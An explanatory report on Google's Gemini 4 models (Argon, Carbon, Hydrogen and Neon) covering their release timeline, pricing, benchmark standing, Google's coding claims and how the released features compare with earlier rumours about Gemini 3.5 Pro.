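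Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been trying to unite Google's coding tools in the spring, introduced the new generation publicly, signing the announcement and the launch post for both Argon and its successor, Carbon.

### Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google announced Argon on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" that was "rolling out soon". Google had promised 3.5 Pro for June, but it gave no release month for Argon. It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers only 13 days later, on 13 October, according to Kavukcuoglu's launch post, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

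Argon skipped the preview stage. It was the first general-purpose flagship since Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released as a finished product, and it arrived 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Consumers needed a paid plan. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, wrote that subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans would get it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode. ("AI Pro" is the name of a subscription and has nothing to do with the Pro models.)

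Carbon followed the same timetable. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. Selected security specialists got it first. *Google、最先端AIモデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」発表* (石井, 2026) reported that Google would then extend access to trusted partners through its Fairwind Program. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November, again after 13 days.

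Two cheaper models completed the family within eight days. The table gives the dates and standard prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column is an interpretation, because Google dropped the names Pro and Flash for Gemini 4.

| Model | General availability | Input | Output | Google's emphasis | Closest older line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 4.00 | 20.00 | Long, complex work | Pro |
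| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 4.00 | 20.00 | Long, complex work | Pro |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 1.50 | 7.50 | Speed and everyday coding | Flash |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 3.00 | 15.00 | Strong coding with short waits | Between the two |

Hydrogen has the clearest predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google published instructions for moving from 3.8 Flash to Hydrogen, and Hydrogen's price matches what 3.8 Flash is due to cost in January. Neon has no obvious predecessor. It costs twice as much as Hydrogen and three quarters as much as Carbon, and Google Cloud lists both Neon and Carbon as "frontier" models.

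The chemical names do not indicate size or quality. Argon has the highest atomic number of the four elements, but Carbon replaces it. Google announced on 1 December that from 15 December Argon would no longer be available separately and requests for it would go to Carbon. Argon, the flagship that customers had waited for since the spring, was therefore due to be available separately for nine weeks.

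Argon and Carbon are probably close relatives. Google Cloud describes them in identical words, they cost the same, and developers can switch between them without changing their software. Google warned that Carbon may reason for longer than Argon on hard tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Argon may have been an earlier stage of the same model, released as soon as it was good enough, but Google's notes do not confirm this.

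Google also made separate versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon for cybersecurity, which only approved customers can use.

### Whether the gap had closed

Argon's main comparative result at launch was first place on the Vals Index, Vals AI's combined set of tests of work in areas such as finance, coding, law and tax. Google cited the ranking in its launch material, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Google's position had improved greatly since August, when 凤凰网 put it eighth among AI companies on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese laboratories.

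Those are different indexes, so the change from eighth to first exaggerates the improvement by an unknown amount. A combined ranking also doesn't show which model is best at coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index in February but placed seventh in coding on Arena. Argon could likewise have led the Vals Index by scoring well enough in finance or law to offset weaker coding.

Newsroom America reported Google's claim that its engineers who used Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more code written with agents and had nearly a third fewer rollbacks. A rollback removes a change that caused problems after engineers added it.

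The size of this improvement depends on what Google counted. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third while submissions rose by 35%, rollbacks per submission fell by about half (0.67 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.50). If the rate per submission fell by a third, total rollbacks fell by only about 10% (0.67 × 1.35 ≈ 0.90). Either result would be good, because producing more code usually means more mistakes.

But the figures show only that Argon was better for these engineers than whatever Google model they had used before, which may have been a Flash model. Engineers who adopt a new tool early may also differ from those who don't. And since Google restricts its staff's use of Claude Code, few of them could say whether Argon was better than Anthropic's models.

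One of Google's examples does address the weakness that people described in June. The Chrome team used Argon to reorganize Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, which has about 40 million lines of code. The team had to separate the part that handles web pages from an old folder of about 6 million lines, and Google said Argon helped the team finish months of work in weeks. The change will let a live page move from a tab to a side panel without reloading.

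This is much more like SWE-Bench Pro than Terminal-Bench, but far larger. At roughly ten tokens per line, the old folder alone would be about 60 million tokens, or 57 times what Argon can take in at once. The model must therefore search for the relevant parts, keep track of what it has learned and work through many steps, which is where Google's models had been weakest.

Google's other examples were closer to its existing strengths. Argon made xTB, a quantum chemistry program, run 2.3 times as fast, and made one of Google's small open models run 2.85 times as fast. Speed is easy to measure, so Argon can try a change, time it and try again. Gemini 3.5 Flash had already done well on tasks with clear goals like this.

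Google did not immediately make its best model the default in its own tools. When CodeMender, its security tool, began to support Argon on 13 October, Gemini 3.8 Flash remained the default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In November, Google made Hydrogen the default instead of Carbon in the Antigravity agent it offers to developers. Google probably chose smaller models as the defaults because they cost less.

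Customers could also compare Argon with its competitors on Google Cloud, which sells other companies' models. Google Cloud had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, just before Google announced Argon. In June, the models to beat had been Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so a model that only caught up with those two would have been behind again by October.

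The tests have also changed. Artificial Analysis's index now uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead of 2.1, along with a harder selection from Humanity's Last Exam. It has also added FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of the test on which Fable 5 did well in June, so Gemini 4's scores on these tests are not comparable with the June figures. First place on the Vals Index in October also does not show how Gemini 4 Carbon compares with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

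Google probably had a competitive flagship again by mid-October, with substantially better coding. Oberoi also thought the scores Google published with the announcement looked "highly competitive" in agentic work. The evidence that Google had caught up in coding is weaker, because it comes largely from Google's own engineers. The June claim of a gap in reasoning never came with a test result, so there is no June figure to compare Gemini 4 with.

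### What Google delivered and what the rumours had promised

Argon was a different model from 3.5 Pro, so its features cannot prove or disprove the rumours about 3.5 Pro. They do show what Google chose to include in the flagship it eventually released. The table compares Argon and 3.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Feature | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Pro, as rumoured | Gemini 4 Argon, as released |
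|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | 2 million tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Longest answer | 65,536 tokens | No widely repeated figure | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Reasoning options | Includes Deep Think | Deep Think | Low, medium and high thinking levels |
| Input / output price per million tokens | $2 / $12 | From about $2 / $12 to $15 / $60 | $2 / $10 at first, then $4 / $20 |
| Release status | Preview | General availability in June | General availability in October |

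Gemini 3 Pro offered a context window of about one million tokens in November 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Argon kept the same size, and Neon also has a one-million-token window. Gemini 4 therefore did not bring the two-million-token window that had been assumed for Google's next flagship, whatever Google had planned for 3.5 Pro.

The maximum length of the model's output grew instead, by a factor of 16, from 65,536 tokens to about a million. A developer's program receives a very long answer in parts, and requests each new part by sending back a marker that came with the previous one. Few people want to read a 600,000-word answer, but reasoning tokens also count as output, and an agent that works on a difficult program for hours can use far more than 65,536 tokens. A full million-token output costs about $21 at the standard price.

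Google also lowered its charge for reusing stored text to 5% of the normal input price, down from 10% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before charges for answers and storage, filling Argon's context window costs about $4.19 the first time, and each later question about the same material costs about 21 cents.

Deep Think is harder to compare. Google Cloud's entry for Argon does not mention it, but the entry covers Google's service for businesses, and Google has also sold Deep Think through its consumer subscriptions, so the omission does not show that Gemini 4 lacks the mode. The entry lists three thinking levels, which let developers control how much the model reasons before answering. Hydrogen and Neon have a fourth, "xhigh". These settings do part of the same job as Deep Think.

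Argon's standard price of $4 for input and $20 for output is much lower than the highest guess for 3.5 Pro, which was about $15 and $60, from Tech Times. FutureSearch's estimate of $4.33 and $24.33 was much closer. Argon's output was cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro's during the introductory period, but its standard output price is $8 higher.

Tech Times had also predicted that Google would offer 3.5 Pro first to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans. Subscribers and developers got access to Argon on the same day, but consumers needed the more expensive Ultra plan to use it in Antigravity.
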